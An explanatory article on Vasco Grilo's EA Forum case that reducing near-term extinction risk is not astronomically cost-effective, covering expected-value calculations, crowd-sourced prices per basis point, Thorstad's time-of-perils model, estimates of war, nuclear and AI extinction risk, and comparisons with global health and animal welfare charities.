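# Vasco Grilo's case that reducing extinction risk is not astronomically cost-effective

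## The calculation Grilo began by accepting

Vasco Grilo is a quantitative researcher who posts on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In 2023 and 2024 he argued there that spending to reduce near-term extinction risk, the chance that all humans die out in the next few decades, does far less good than its advocates calculate. He had used their calculation in his own posts in 2022 and chosen his donations based on it.

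The calculation starts from how large the future could be. If humanity avoids extinction, it may last for millions or billions of years and spread beyond Earth, so that nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Longtermists, who care greatly about how present choices affect those later people, conclude that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction does enormous good. Such reductions are usually called "astronomically cost-effective", meaning that their effects on the far future produce so much expected value per dollar that ordinary charity looks negligible in comparison.

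### Two numbers multiplied

Researchers usually state reductions in risk in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001 as a probability, so a project that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% reduces it by one basis point. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk that everyone dies by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting people who would be born later.

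Writers often use "extinction risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably, but extinction risk is the narrower term. Existential risk is the probability that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. A dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people still alive. Human extinction would not be existential if humans left successors who made the future valuable. Most of the prices below refer to existential risk, and Grilo assumed that the people who supplied them would have given similar figures for extinction.

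The standard calculation is then a single multiplication:

expected good per dollar = reduction in risk per dollar × expected value of the future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a famous version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He used an estimate that a technologically mature civilisation running minds as software could produce 10^52 lives of ordinary length, and gave it only a 1% chance of being correct. Even so, he wrote, cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would do 10^11 times as much good as saving a billion people. Grilo found an error in the arithmetic. One per cent of 10^52 is 10^50 lives, and the cut in risk is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. The product is 10^30 lives, which is 10^21 times a billion, not 10^11 times.

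Grilo called this a nitpick, and it doesn't weaken Bostrom's conclusion, because the corrected figure is ten billion times more favourable to it. Still, a calculation is worth re-examining when a factor of ten billion doesn't change its conclusion.

Grilo wrote out his own version of the calculation in June 2024, by then in order to reject it. He used a reduction in risk of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar and supposed that the future holds between 10^23 and 10^54 lives, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The mean of that distribution is 1.40 × 10^52 lives, and multiplying it by the risk reduction gives 3.04 × 10^39 lives per dollar. About 90% of the mean comes from futures with between 10^53 and 10^54 lives, which have a probability of roughly 3%.

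With a second number that large, the conclusion holds for almost any value of the first. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, used much more cautious inputs, according to a *Paper summary* of their *The case for strong longtermism*. They estimated that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2,200,000. That is about $55 trillion per basis point, which is very expensive, but with 10^24 future lives at stake it still yields around 200 million lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for the best near-term giving.

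### Where the price of a basis point comes from

The figure of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar comes from answers to a question on the Forum. In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher who posts as Linch, asked how many dollars effective altruists should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Grilo collected the answers in September 2022, added one he had received privately, and converted them all to basis points per billion dollars.

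| Respondent | Basis points per $1 billion | Cost of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 0.05 | $20 billion |
| Anonymous | 1 | $1 billion |
| Oliver Habryka | 1 | $1 billion |
| Linchuan Zhang | 3.33 | $300 million |
| Simon Skade | 6 | $167 million |
| William Kiely | 10 | $100 million |
| Median | 2.17 | $461 million |

The median of 2.17 basis points per billion dollars is 2.17 × 10^-4 divided by 10^9, or 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar. Dividing one basis point, 10^-4, by that figure gives about $460 million per basis point. Because the list has six entries, the median is the midpoint between Zhang's answer and the pair at 1. If Grilo had averaged those middle answers in dollars per basis point instead, he would have got $650 million.

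None of the figures in the table came from measurement. Habryka offered a "very rough gut estimate". Zhang worked backwards from a single intervention that people had recently become willing to fund, but he declined to name it. Kiely started from someone else's guess that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety work, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. He then calculated the price that would make the guess true, and acknowledged that this was the wrong method. Open Philanthropy's figure came from a podcast interview in which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, mentioned $200 trillion per world saved and described the estimate as conservative.

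David Denkenberger, who studies food supply in global catastrophes, objected that the answers were to different questions, since Open Philanthropy's estimate was for the last dollar it would ever spend and the others were for grants at the time. Grilo replied that money was reasonably interchangeable between funders and that Open Philanthropy had meant its number to be low. A week after Grilo's table appeared, Zhang added a note to his answer saying that his estimates were off the cuff, that he now leaned towards a higher price, and that he worried other people would rely on his estimates too heavily in their work.

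A deeper problem is that a funding bar is the worst deal a funder would accept, not a measure of what a dollar achieves. Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suspects that confusing the two has inflated the value people put on longtermist projects. He gives the example of his headphones, which were worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and peace of mind, though it would have been foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost under $500. Similarly, reducing existential risk by a basis point may be worth billions to the world, but a donor choosing between projects should still look for the cheapest way to do it.

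Sempere posted the piece in July 2026, but he had worked out the numbers years earlier on a commission from SoGive, a charity-research group, and he calls it "very old work". He derived his thresholds from first principles:

- At about $5.4 million per basis point, a funder should pay eagerly. That is roughly what a basis point would cost if the whole community's capital, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, could buy away the whole risk, which he put at 7% to 30%.
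- At a median of $26.7 million, a project matches technical AI safety research. Here he guessed that the AI safety community had so far removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk, and divided by its cost. The result could lie anywhere from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.
- Beyond about $3 billion, no one should fund the project. He imagined tens of millions of people working for decades to take a risk from 100% to zero, and took the cost of that effort as the most humanity could spend.

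The cost of reducing extinction risk is uncertain. Grilo's median is about 17 times the AI safety benchmark and well below the ceiling. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* put the annual cost of lowering extinction risk by 0.01% between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion, a range that starts above Grilo's median and ends several thousand times higher.

### Grilo's use of the figures in 2022

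Grilo first applied his table to a climate charity. He set the existential risk from climate change at one basis point and divided it by the greenhouse gases he expected humanity to emit by 2100. He then estimated what it would cost the Climate Change Fund of Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors, to prevent emissions. By his estimate, the fund would reduce existential risk by 0.64 basis points per billion dollars, under a third of the median bar. He concluded that the best climate work was not among the most effective ways to reduce existential risk.

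The same post contains the standard calculation. Grilo assumed a population of ten billion lasting ten billion years, which makes 10^18 lives. On that assumption, preventing a tonne of emissions would save 27.5 future lives by lowering existential risk and 0.000226 lives this century by reducing heat deaths. The far-future benefit was therefore more than 100,000 times the benefit this century.

Eight days later he calculated an "x-risk footprint" for the average human. He took Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk over a century, from the book *The Precipice*, converted it to an annual risk of 0.182% and divided by the world's population. Each person's share was about 0.23 in a trillion, which he calculated a donation of $1.07 to the Long-Term Future Fund would cancel. He got the $1.07 by assuming that a dollar to the fund lowers risk by the median of his table, so he was using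 opinions about acceptable prices to estimate what a donation achieves. Grilo warned that the result was "not resilient" and could be off by a factor of a hundred.

He also acted on this view. On 23 November 2022 he wrote in *Where are you donating this year, and why?*, a thread by Lizka and MichaelA (2022), that he gave 10% of his net income and would send it to the Long-Term Future Fund. Following a talk by Greaves, he reasoned that most of the expected good done by any intervention, including a global health programme, lies in its long-term effects. He added that people can better increase those effects by aiming at them, so longtermist interventions tend to be better. The claim about aiming is a rule of thumb about effort. It doesn't show how much better these interventions are, or whether donors can affect the far future as they intend. Grilo (2024) reported in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10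 k€ that AI will not kill us* that 78% of everything he had donated by June 2024 had gone to that fund, although by then he preferred animal welfare.

### What safety this century is worth

The other number, the value of the future, depends on how long humanity lasts, and therefore on risks in later centuries that a donor today may not affect at all. The philosopher David Thorstad made this point in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a blog series that he and Eevee shared on the Forum. He examined a more modest example from Bostrom, in which total risk over all time falls by one millionth of one percentage point. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in every one of ten million centuries must stay below about two in a million, so an intervention that sounds small would have to make the world almost perfectly safe permanently.

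Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had already extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that makes the effect easy to see. Let each century that humanity survives have value v, and let r be the risk of catastrophe in each century, always the same. Humanity gets the first century's value with probability 1 − r, the second's with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is

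V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

If an intervention removes all of this century's risk but doesn't change the risk in later centuries, every term loses one factor of 1 − r, and the sum becomes v/r. The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v. This is the value of one extra century, whatever the level of risk, because humanity faces the same risk afterwards as before. At a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v, and at 0.1% it rises from 999v to 1,000v.

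A single basis point is worth 0.0001 × v/r, which is 0.0005v at r = 20% and 0.1v at r = 0.1%. In this model, a more dangerous world makes each basis point less valuable, since humanity will probably die of something else soon after. Thorstad found the same tendency across a range of modelling assumptions. Yet people usually argue for the cause by stressing how dangerous the world is.

The longtermist's solution is the time of perils hypothesis, under which extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Its supporters point to humanity settling many star systems, after which no single disaster could reach everyone, or to advanced AI that either destroys humanity or brings most other dangers under control. If the risk is r in this century only and a lower level s in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one basis point is worth 0.0001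 × v/s, with s replacing r in the formula.

| Risk per century | Value of one basis point now | Value of removing all risk this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 0.0005v | v |
| 0.1% for ever | 0.1v | v |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 0.1v | 200v |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 0.014v | 28v |

If the later risk were one in a million per century, the third row would read 100v for the basis point and 200,000v for complete safety. The last row shows that a long period of peril reduces the gain, because humanity has to survive nine more dangerous centuries to obtain it. Thorstad argued that the hypothesis lacks good support, and there is an obvious tension between believing that the world is extremely dangerous and believing that it will soon become extremely safe.

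Without a time of perils, the value of reducing extinction risk is no longer astronomical, but the work may still be very cost-effective. Take v to be ten billion lives. At a constant risk of 20% per century, one basis point of risk reduction is worth five million lives. Saving a life then costs $92 at Grilo's figure of $460 million per basis point, and $50,000 at $250 billion per basis point. Cost-effectiveness now depends on the price of risk reduction, which hardly mattered in Bostrom's calculation and which people had guessed. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that corrections of this kind push the value of mitigation well below leading estimates. He also reworked a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which in its most favourable version had put the cost of a life-year at a few dollars or less. When he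 assumed a 20% risk per century and counted only the risk removed in this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000.

Grilo was not yet persuaded in 2023, when he replied to Thorstad that most of the expected value of reducing risk comes from worlds where the time of perils hypothesis is true, so the calculation should use those worlds. He supposed a risk of 10% per century for three centuries and almost none afterwards. Total risk is then 27.1%, and reducing risk in the first century by one basis point lowers the total by 0.81 of a basis point, so the distinction between risk this century and risk over all time makes little difference. With 10^28 future lives and a cost of $250 billion, he got 4 × 10^12 lives per dollar. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the hypothesis is true would give four lives per dollar.

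Thorstad replied that his corrections have some force even if there is a time of perils, and much more if there is not. Grilo agreed that there was a tension between high risk now and safety later, and said he was very unsure how large the biological risk was. At that point he still guessed that longtermist interventions "will tend to be much more cost-effective".

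## Low extinction estimates and comparisons with other charities, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Grilo took his risk estimate from Ord. By early 2024 he was estimating risks himself, and his figure for nuclear war was more than a million times lower than Ord's. He was also comparing work to reduce extinction risk with charities that produce results within a few years. If extinction is very unlikely, donors have little risk to reduce. Even if the risk is sizeable, other charities may be good enough to be a better use of their money.

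### Extinction by war

In January 2024 Grilo responded to the researcher Stephen Clare, who had estimated the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%. Clare relied on a power law, under which each tenfold increase in deaths reduces a war's likelihood by the same factor. Grilo objected that a power law has no upper limit. It treats an increase from 800 million deaths to 8 billion as being as likely as an increase from 8 billion to 80 billion, although the world population is only 8 billion. He expected the true probability to fall faster for the deadliest wars.

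Grilo took data on annual combatant deaths from fighting, disease or starvation between 1816 and 2014, and divided the deaths by world population. He kept only the deadliest 10% of years, about twenty, and assumed that civilians died in equal numbers. He then fitted 111 types of curve and used each to calculate the probability that a year's deaths would reach the whole population. The 100 best-fitting curves gave a median probability of 6.36 × 10^-14 a year, or about one in 16 trillion. In the worst year in the data, war deaths were roughly 0.3% of the world population, so he was extrapolating more than three-hundredfold to reach extinction.

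The curves fit the data about equally well but give annual extinction risks ranging from zero to about 3%. When Grilo used a power law, he got 0.0122% a year, almost the same as Clare's 0.0124%. He and Clare therefore disagree about which curves to trust and how to combine them. The mean annual risk across Grilo's hundred best curves is 0.132%, about 20 billion times the median.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for something close to the mean, because if someone has ten models and no reason to prefer any of them, their probability of extinction is the average of the ten models' estimates. Grilo replied that a single extreme curve can then determine the result. The mean of his 33 best-fitting curves was around 10^-13, and adding the 34th raised it to 6.45 × 10^-6. He also said that a risk as high as Clare's estimate requires at least a 14.8% chance of extinction in any year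 when war kills a tenth of humanity, which he found far too high. Clare thought it high "though perhaps not ludicrously high".

Grilo's reply is a good reason to give the extreme curves less weight. The median discounts them much more than that, because it ignores how high their estimates are, so a curve that gives 3% counts no more than one that gives 10^-12. Grilo warned that his estimate could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for twenty years, told him that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science".

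A month later Grilo built a model of nuclear war by multiplying three probabilities:

annual extinction risk = 1.31% × 4.22% × 10^-6 = 5.53 × 10^-10

The first is the chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, which he derived from a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. The second is the chance that the war puts enough soot into the stratosphere to leave the world short of food. He estimated this by simulating the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities and the soot from the fires. The third is the chance that such a famine kills everyone, which he set at one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

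The last factor lowers the result most and has the weakest support. A commenter objected that Grilo used how long mammal species last in general, a million years, when he should have used their chances of surviving a worldwide famine. Grilo answered that humans would be as vulnerable as an ordinary mammal only in such a famine. He also cited a guess by Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, that a war producing nearly twice as much soot would carry an extinction risk of 0.001% to 0.01%. Oman's guess is 10 to 100 times Grilo's factor, though for a worse disaster.

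Grilo combined the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

√(6.36 × 10^-14 × 5.53 × 10^-10) = 5.93 × 10^-12

The arithmetic mean is about 2.8 × 10^-10, or 47 times higher than the geometric mean. It is the natural choice for someone who thinks the two models are equally likely to be right. A geometric mean falls to zero if either estimate is zero, and some of Grilo's war curves gave exactly zero. But the choice matters little in practice here, because even 2.8 × 10^-10 is only one in 3.6 billion a year.

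### Model uncertainty and new weapons

A more damaging objection is that both models could be wrong. One critic on the Forum put it in terms of betting odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the annual risk is 10^-5 and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. The overall risk is then at least 10^-6, however good the reasons for thinking it is practically zero. Grilo agreed with the arithmetic but expected his estimate to stay extremely low. It can stay that low only if he gives the 10^-5 figure a credence below about one in 1.7 million.

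Grilo defended this by saying that a model deserves less weight when its predictions conflict with the historical record. He compared his result with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent track record) gave an annual risk of extinction from nuclear war of 3.57 × 10^-6. He said that for this estimate to be correct, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. The critic didn't find this surprising, because when a model gives a tiny probability, nearly all the real risk lies in the chance that the model is wrong. Before 2008, for example, bankers' models gave practically no chance to mortgage defaults that then happened.

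Grilo said he had set the famine factor at one in a million to allow for unknown dangers, and would otherwise have made it much lower. But that factor covers only what happens after food runs short, so it leaves out dangers such as a state releasing its biological weapons during the war.

Clare's main objection was that past wars are a poor guide to future ones. About a third of the dataset comes from before 1900, when a war across several continents with modern weapons was impossible. Countries now have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and research on biological and autonomous weapons continues. Clare could not believe that the annual chance of such a world destroying itself was only 1 in 15 trillion.

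Grilo conceded that weapons technology might justify a much higher estimate, but he thought the evidence would have to be extraordinary. He replied that:

- the area that countries could destroy in a nuclear first strike had fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962;
- deaths in conflict, as a share of world population, showed no clear trend over six centuries;
- people usually get better at preventing damage as they get better at causing it.

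The first point applies only to nuclear weapons. The other two are about averages over long periods, and they provide little information about a weapon nobody has used.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who also thought Ord's nuclear figure too high, agreed with Grilo that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone directly, but argued that most of its existential risk is indirect. It could, for instance, wreck international cooperation or leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI. Grilo said he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to a permanent AI-enforced regime this century was below 10^-8. He gave no model for this, and acknowledged that a crucial question was whether extinction risk is a good proxy for the long-term harm of nuclear war.

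### The risk from AI and the Colbourn bet

Grilo thought AI much more dangerous than war. In February 2024 he put the annual risk of extinction from AI at 10^-5. He compared advanced AI to a new species competing with humans, again started from the million-year lifespan of a mammal species, and raised the result tenfold on his own judgement. In June he guessed that extinction risk over the next ten years was 10^-7 a year, or about one in a million in total. That is a hundred times lower than his February figure for AI alone, and he did not explain the change.

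| Estimate | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters, early 2024: AI destroys humanity by 2050 | about 0.14% |
| Ord: existential catastrophe from AI | 0.105% |
| Tournament's nuclear experts: extinction from nuclear war | 0.0043% |
| Grilo, February 2024: extinction from AI | 0.001% |
| Tournament's superforecasters: extinction from nuclear war | 0.00036% |
| Grilo, June 2024: extinction | 0.00001% |

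The superforecasters' figure for nuclear war alone is 36 times Grilo's June figure. Ord's estimate for AI is about 10,000 times as high, though it includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

Grilo bet on his view against Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn expected AI as capable as humans within five years, with about a 90% chance of doom if it arrived. Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000 in 2024. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. At the time of the bet, Grilo favoured The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals.

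The bet doesn't test the figure of 10^-7. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive 60% of the payment for the bet to beat investing the money, so someone who put the chance of extinction by 2027 at 10% could have accepted the same terms. The bet is also weak evidence of Colbourn's odds, because he said he bet mainly to signal how seriously he took the danger. One commenter pointed out that Colbourn could probably have borrowed the money more cheaply.

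### The price of a life today

A donor can compare extinction work with other charities by counting only people now alive. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so at Grilo's price of $460 million per basis point, each life costs about $580. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, recommends charities that save a life for roughly $5,000. On these figures, reducing extinction risk is nearly nine times as cost-effective as those charities.

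This result relies on the $460 million figure, which is weak because it came from opinions about what donors should pay. It also assumes that the price stays the same as spending grows. Ben Todd of the careers group 80,000 Hours suggested that, once others had spent the tens of billions he expected, an extra dollar would probably achieve 10 to 100 times less than a dollar from the first billion. If the price rises tenfold, saving a life costs $5,800, and GiveWell's charities are slightly more cost-effective.

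Grilo's low risk estimate limits the benefit more severely. If the chance of extinction over a decade is one in a million, eliminating it would save 8,000 expected lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $40 million. By Grilo's own count, funders spent $114 million on AI safety in 2023. If his estimate is right, that work would save fewer expected lives per dollar than GiveWell's charities even if it eliminated the risk, counting only the benefit of preventing extinction. Eliminating a risk of 1% per decade, close to Ord's figure for AI, would save 80 million expected lives, which would cost $400 billion at GiveWell's price.

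Spending $114 million a year for ten years to remove a tenth of the decade's extinction risk would match GiveWell's cost per life saved if that risk were about 0.03%. This is nearly 300 times Grilo's estimate but far below Ord's.

Counting only extinction also leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Grilo had estimated a 3.29 × 10^-6 chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war would kill half of humanity before 2050, which amounts to about 13,000 expected deaths. His estimate for extinction from nuclear war over the same period amounts to about one expected death.

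Grilo argued that donors should judge efforts to reduce deaths from nuclear war by standard cost-benefit analysis. He thought extinction from nuclear war was extremely unlikely, and expected donors who wanted to prevent extinction to achieve far more by supporting work on AI. Some work on nuclear war does well by standard cost-benefit analysis. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research estimated that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals was 5,250 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Grilo guessed that the true figure was 1% of that, which would still make the lobbying about 50 times as cost-effective as those charities. In April 2024 he argued that saving lives in normal times helps the far future more than saving lives during catastrophes, and in June he published a cost-effectiveness estimate for epidemic and pandemic preparedness.

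### Chickens

Grilo thought donors could do much more good by helping farmed animals than by reducing extinction risk or improving global health. He favoured corporate campaigns, which press companies to adopt better standards for chickens, such as keeping laying hens out of cages. In July 2022 he estimated that these campaigns were 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's fund for its top charities. In May 2023 he suggested prioritising animal welfare over global health, citing an estimate that a dollar improves conditions for 15 chicken-years.

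Grilo lowered that to 8.2 chicken-years in June 2024. He divided researcher Saulius Šimčikas's estimate of 41 by five, because Open Philanthropy thought new grants achieved about a fifth as much as past campaigns. He valued the result at 15 DALYs (disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost) averted per dollar, 1,440 times his figure for GiveWell's charities. In later comments on *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, he used 4.59 DALYs per dollar for cage-free campaigns, about 460 times his estimate of roughly 0.01 for GiveWell's charities.

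To convert chicken-years to DALYs, he also used the duration and intensity of the pain the reforms prevent, and the chicken's welfare range, an estimate of how strong its best and worst experiences can be compared with a human's. Dividing 15 DALYs by 8.2 chicken-years gives 1.83 DALYs per chicken-year, so a year of better conditions for one chicken counts for more than a year of healthy human life.

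The weight Grilo gave to severe pain explains the part of this that the welfare range can't. Rethink Priorities, a research group, gave hens an average range of 0.29 in one analysis, assuming they are sentient. In comments up to 2025, Grilo guessed that "hurtful" pain, the second-mildest of four grades, is as intense as fully healthy life, and he gave the two worse grades more weight.

These weights are the main point of dispute. A GiveWell employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, said he placed much lower weight on animals and would reject any weight that made saving children harmful. He admitted he had no tight philosophical defence of this. Another commenter called it motivated reasoning.

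Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, objected that quick estimates usually shrink when researchers spend more time on them. Grilo's multiple fell by a factor of more than 20 after 2022, as Savoie would have expected. If it fell by another factor of 20, the campaigns would still be about 23 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, so rough inputs alone don't change the ranking, although giving animals much less weight could.

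### Rethink Priorities' threshold

In 2023 Rethink Priorities compared all three causes in one model, which counted only people living over the next 120 to 180 years. In this model, existential risk work would have to reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Grilo's median estimate is higher, at 2.17. Scaling the model's results to his estimate gives the second row below.

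| Use of $1,000 | DALYs averted |
|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges | 1,132 |
| Existential risk work at 2.17 basis points per $1 billion | about 250 |
| Cage-free campaigns, much lower welfare ranges | 73 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 19 |

Either cage-free campaigns or existential risk work ranks first, depending on the value placed on a hen's experience. That value also determines whether the campaigns are 59 or 4 times as cost-effective as bed nets, and both figures are far below Grilo's 460.

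His low estimate of extinction risk raises another problem for the second row. A risk of 10^-7 a year would total only 0.15 basis points over 150 years. At 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, $100 million would eliminate all of it.

### Wild animals

Grilo later doubted comparisons that leave out an intervention's effects on other animals. In *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* he argued that saving human lives may do more harm than good in the near term, because the people saved eat farmed animals. He estimated that the suffering of the poultry, fish and shrimp farmed to feed an average person was 15.5 times as great as the person's happiness, and 2.3 times as great in Nigeria.

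Effects on wild animals made these comparisons even harder. Farming uses land, so a change in how much people or livestock eat also changes the number of insects and other small animals. In November 2022, Grilo had already asked whether donors were neglecting arthropods and nematodes, tiny worms abundant in soil. By 2025, he did not know whether wild animals' lives were good or bad overall. He thought GiveWell's top charities were either extremely beneficial or extremely harmful because of their effects on insects, but he could not tell which. He was practically agnostic about whether most actions were good or bad.

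This also undermines his multiples for chickens, since reforms that change how much feed farms need affect wild animals too. He now favoured the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gets producers to stun shrimp electrically before slaughter. Stunning doesn't change how much the shrimp eat, so he expected only minor effects on wild animals. He estimated that the project had been 173 times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns.

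### The missing far future

All these comparisons cover a couple of centuries at most. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, preferred to assess interventions this way because he expected their effects to fade with time. Advocates of reducing extinction risk reply that the comparisons omit nearly everything at stake, and low risk estimates do not answer this objection. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10^-12. If the future holds 1.40 × 10^52 expected lives, removing that risk for one year is worth 8 × 10^40 lives. To reject that result, he had to show that preventing extinction now does not secure a proportional share of the future's value.

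## The June 2024 argument that the benefit fades

On 9 June 2024 Grilo argued that the benefit of reducing extinction risk fades. The standard calculation multiplies the reduction in risk by the size of the future, which with his own inputs gave 3.04 × 10^39 lives per dollar. Grilo denied that reducing the risk secures a proportional share of the future, though he did not dispute that the future could be as large as the calculation assumes.

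### The numbers under attack

The larger input, 1.40 × 10^52 expected future lives, comes from Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, which contains estimates of the size of the future under many different assumptions. Grilo took two of them as limits. The lower, 10^23 lives, was meant for "an extremely conservative reader". The upper, 10^54, supposes that digital people use all the resources humanity could ever reach. His distribution between these limits, with every tenfold range equally likely, is called loguniform. The mean of such a distribution with limits a and b is

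(b − a)/ln(b/a) = (10^54 − 10^23)/ln(10^31) ≈ 10^54/71.4 = 1.40 × 10^52

The median is only about 3 × 10^38 lives. Grilo noted that the upper limit could be 10^30 times higher if a civilisation waited for the universe to cool before running its computations. Newberry expected fewer lives, about 10^30. Even that would give 2.2 × 10^17 lives per dollar, so the choice of estimate matters little.

Grilo also doubted that human extinction would mean losing the whole future. He had estimated only a 0.0513% chance that the Earth would not fully recover from a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago, where full recovery includes another intelligent species taking humanity's place. He also thought an AI that wiped out humanity would probably be a suitable successor. But even if the chance that extinction meant losing the whole future were 0.0513%, the estimate would fall by a factor of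 only about 2,000, to 1.6 × 10^36 lives per dollar. That is still astronomical, so he needed a different objection.

### Where the probability goes

The multiplication works only if an absolute fall in extinction risk produces an equal proportional rise in the expected value of the future. That requires the probability removed from extinction to be spread over the futures in which humanity survives, in proportion to how likely each already was. About 3% of it would then go to the very largest futures, which account for most of the benefit.

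Grilo argued that lowering extinction risk makes worlds with almost no future value less likely, but need not make astronomically valuable worlds much more likely. He expected most of the probability to move to worlds slightly better than those in which humans die out soon. If "extinction risk" means the chance that nobody is alive in 2050, a slightly better world is one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049 and enjoys the extra time. Grilo accepted that people who work on extinction risk hope for more than this. Many outcomes lie between that world and a universe full of happy digital minds, but he thought the chance of the best outcomes would rise only infinitesimally.

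Grilo illustrated the claim with a sketch of two probability density curves, which show how probability is spread over possible values of the future before and after an intervention. The second curve is lower where the future is worthless, higher at slightly greater values, and practically identical to the first beyond that. He said the particular shape of the distribution didn't matter for his point. That is fair for the original curve, but his point depends on the shape of the difference between the two curves.

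Grilo added that even an astronomically cost-effective project need not be astronomically better than work on global health or animal welfare, since those may affect the far future too. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about longtermism, disagreed with most of the post but accepted this point. He thought that if such calculations are right, a great many actions probably have astronomical expected effects.

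### Fading with value and fading over time

The post's formal claim is that the more a future is worth, the less an intervention adds to its probability, but its evidence is about how long effects last. Grilo observed that the effects people can measure accurately, such as those of global health programmes, fall to zero over time, and he modelled such programmes as improving the world for a few years or decades. In the comments he asked whether there were any interventions whose estimated effects on welfare lasted beyond a few centuries, and he took the lack of examples as strong evidence against lasting effects.

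For most projects the second claim supports the first. If a bed-net programme makes no difference to the world after eighty years, it can't add 10^52 lives. Extinction fits this pattern less well, because a project can stop reducing the risk while the people it saved go on having descendants. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, gives an example. It assumes an extinction risk of about 0.22% a year for a century, roughly one in five in total, and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that ends after 10,000 years. A project halves the risk for five years and then has no further effect on it. Its value is about 28.6 times that of the present year, which is far from astronomical, and Rethink Priorities concluded that great value requires the reduction in risk itself to last fairly long, which may be implausible. But nearly all of the project's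 value comes after it has ended, spread over thousands of years.

Grilo said he expected "rapid diminution", which Thorstad had defined in *The scope of longtermism* as the probability of long-term effects falling quickly as their size increases. The expected effect of an action is then modest, whereas it can be astronomical if probability falls more slowly than size grows. For example, if an action's long-term effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of an effect greater than fifty lives is below one in a million, and astronomical effects add a negligible amount to the expected effect. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Harris describes this as a race between falling probabilities and growing impact.

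Thorstad argues that the effects of most actions fade over time, citing economists who look for historical events with lasting consequences and find surprisingly few. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily hit areas did not differ significantly from the least affected in population, poverty or consumption. Possible exceptions include the African slave trade's effect on trust and incomes, but other researchers dispute many of these exceptions, and most of the events involved also did enormous good or harm at the time.

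This evidence is awkward for Grilo because bombed cities recovered through the work of survivors and newcomers, and extinction would leave no one to rebuild. If societies usually recover from terrible damage, it matters more whether a disaster leaves any survivors.

Thorstad made an exception for some work on extinction, such as the Space Guard Survey, which found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. He thought it might largely escape rapid diminution, because "not being extinct is a status that can last for a very long time", though he said this was less clear if other existential risks are high. On the smallest estimate of the future, 10^13 lives, he put the survey's cost at about $7 per life, but that figure leaves out the chance of an impact. With his stated inputs of one impact in 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an impact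 causes extinction, the survey saves about 1,700 expected lives, at $42,000 each. On larger estimates of the future, the cost still falls to fractions of a penny per life.

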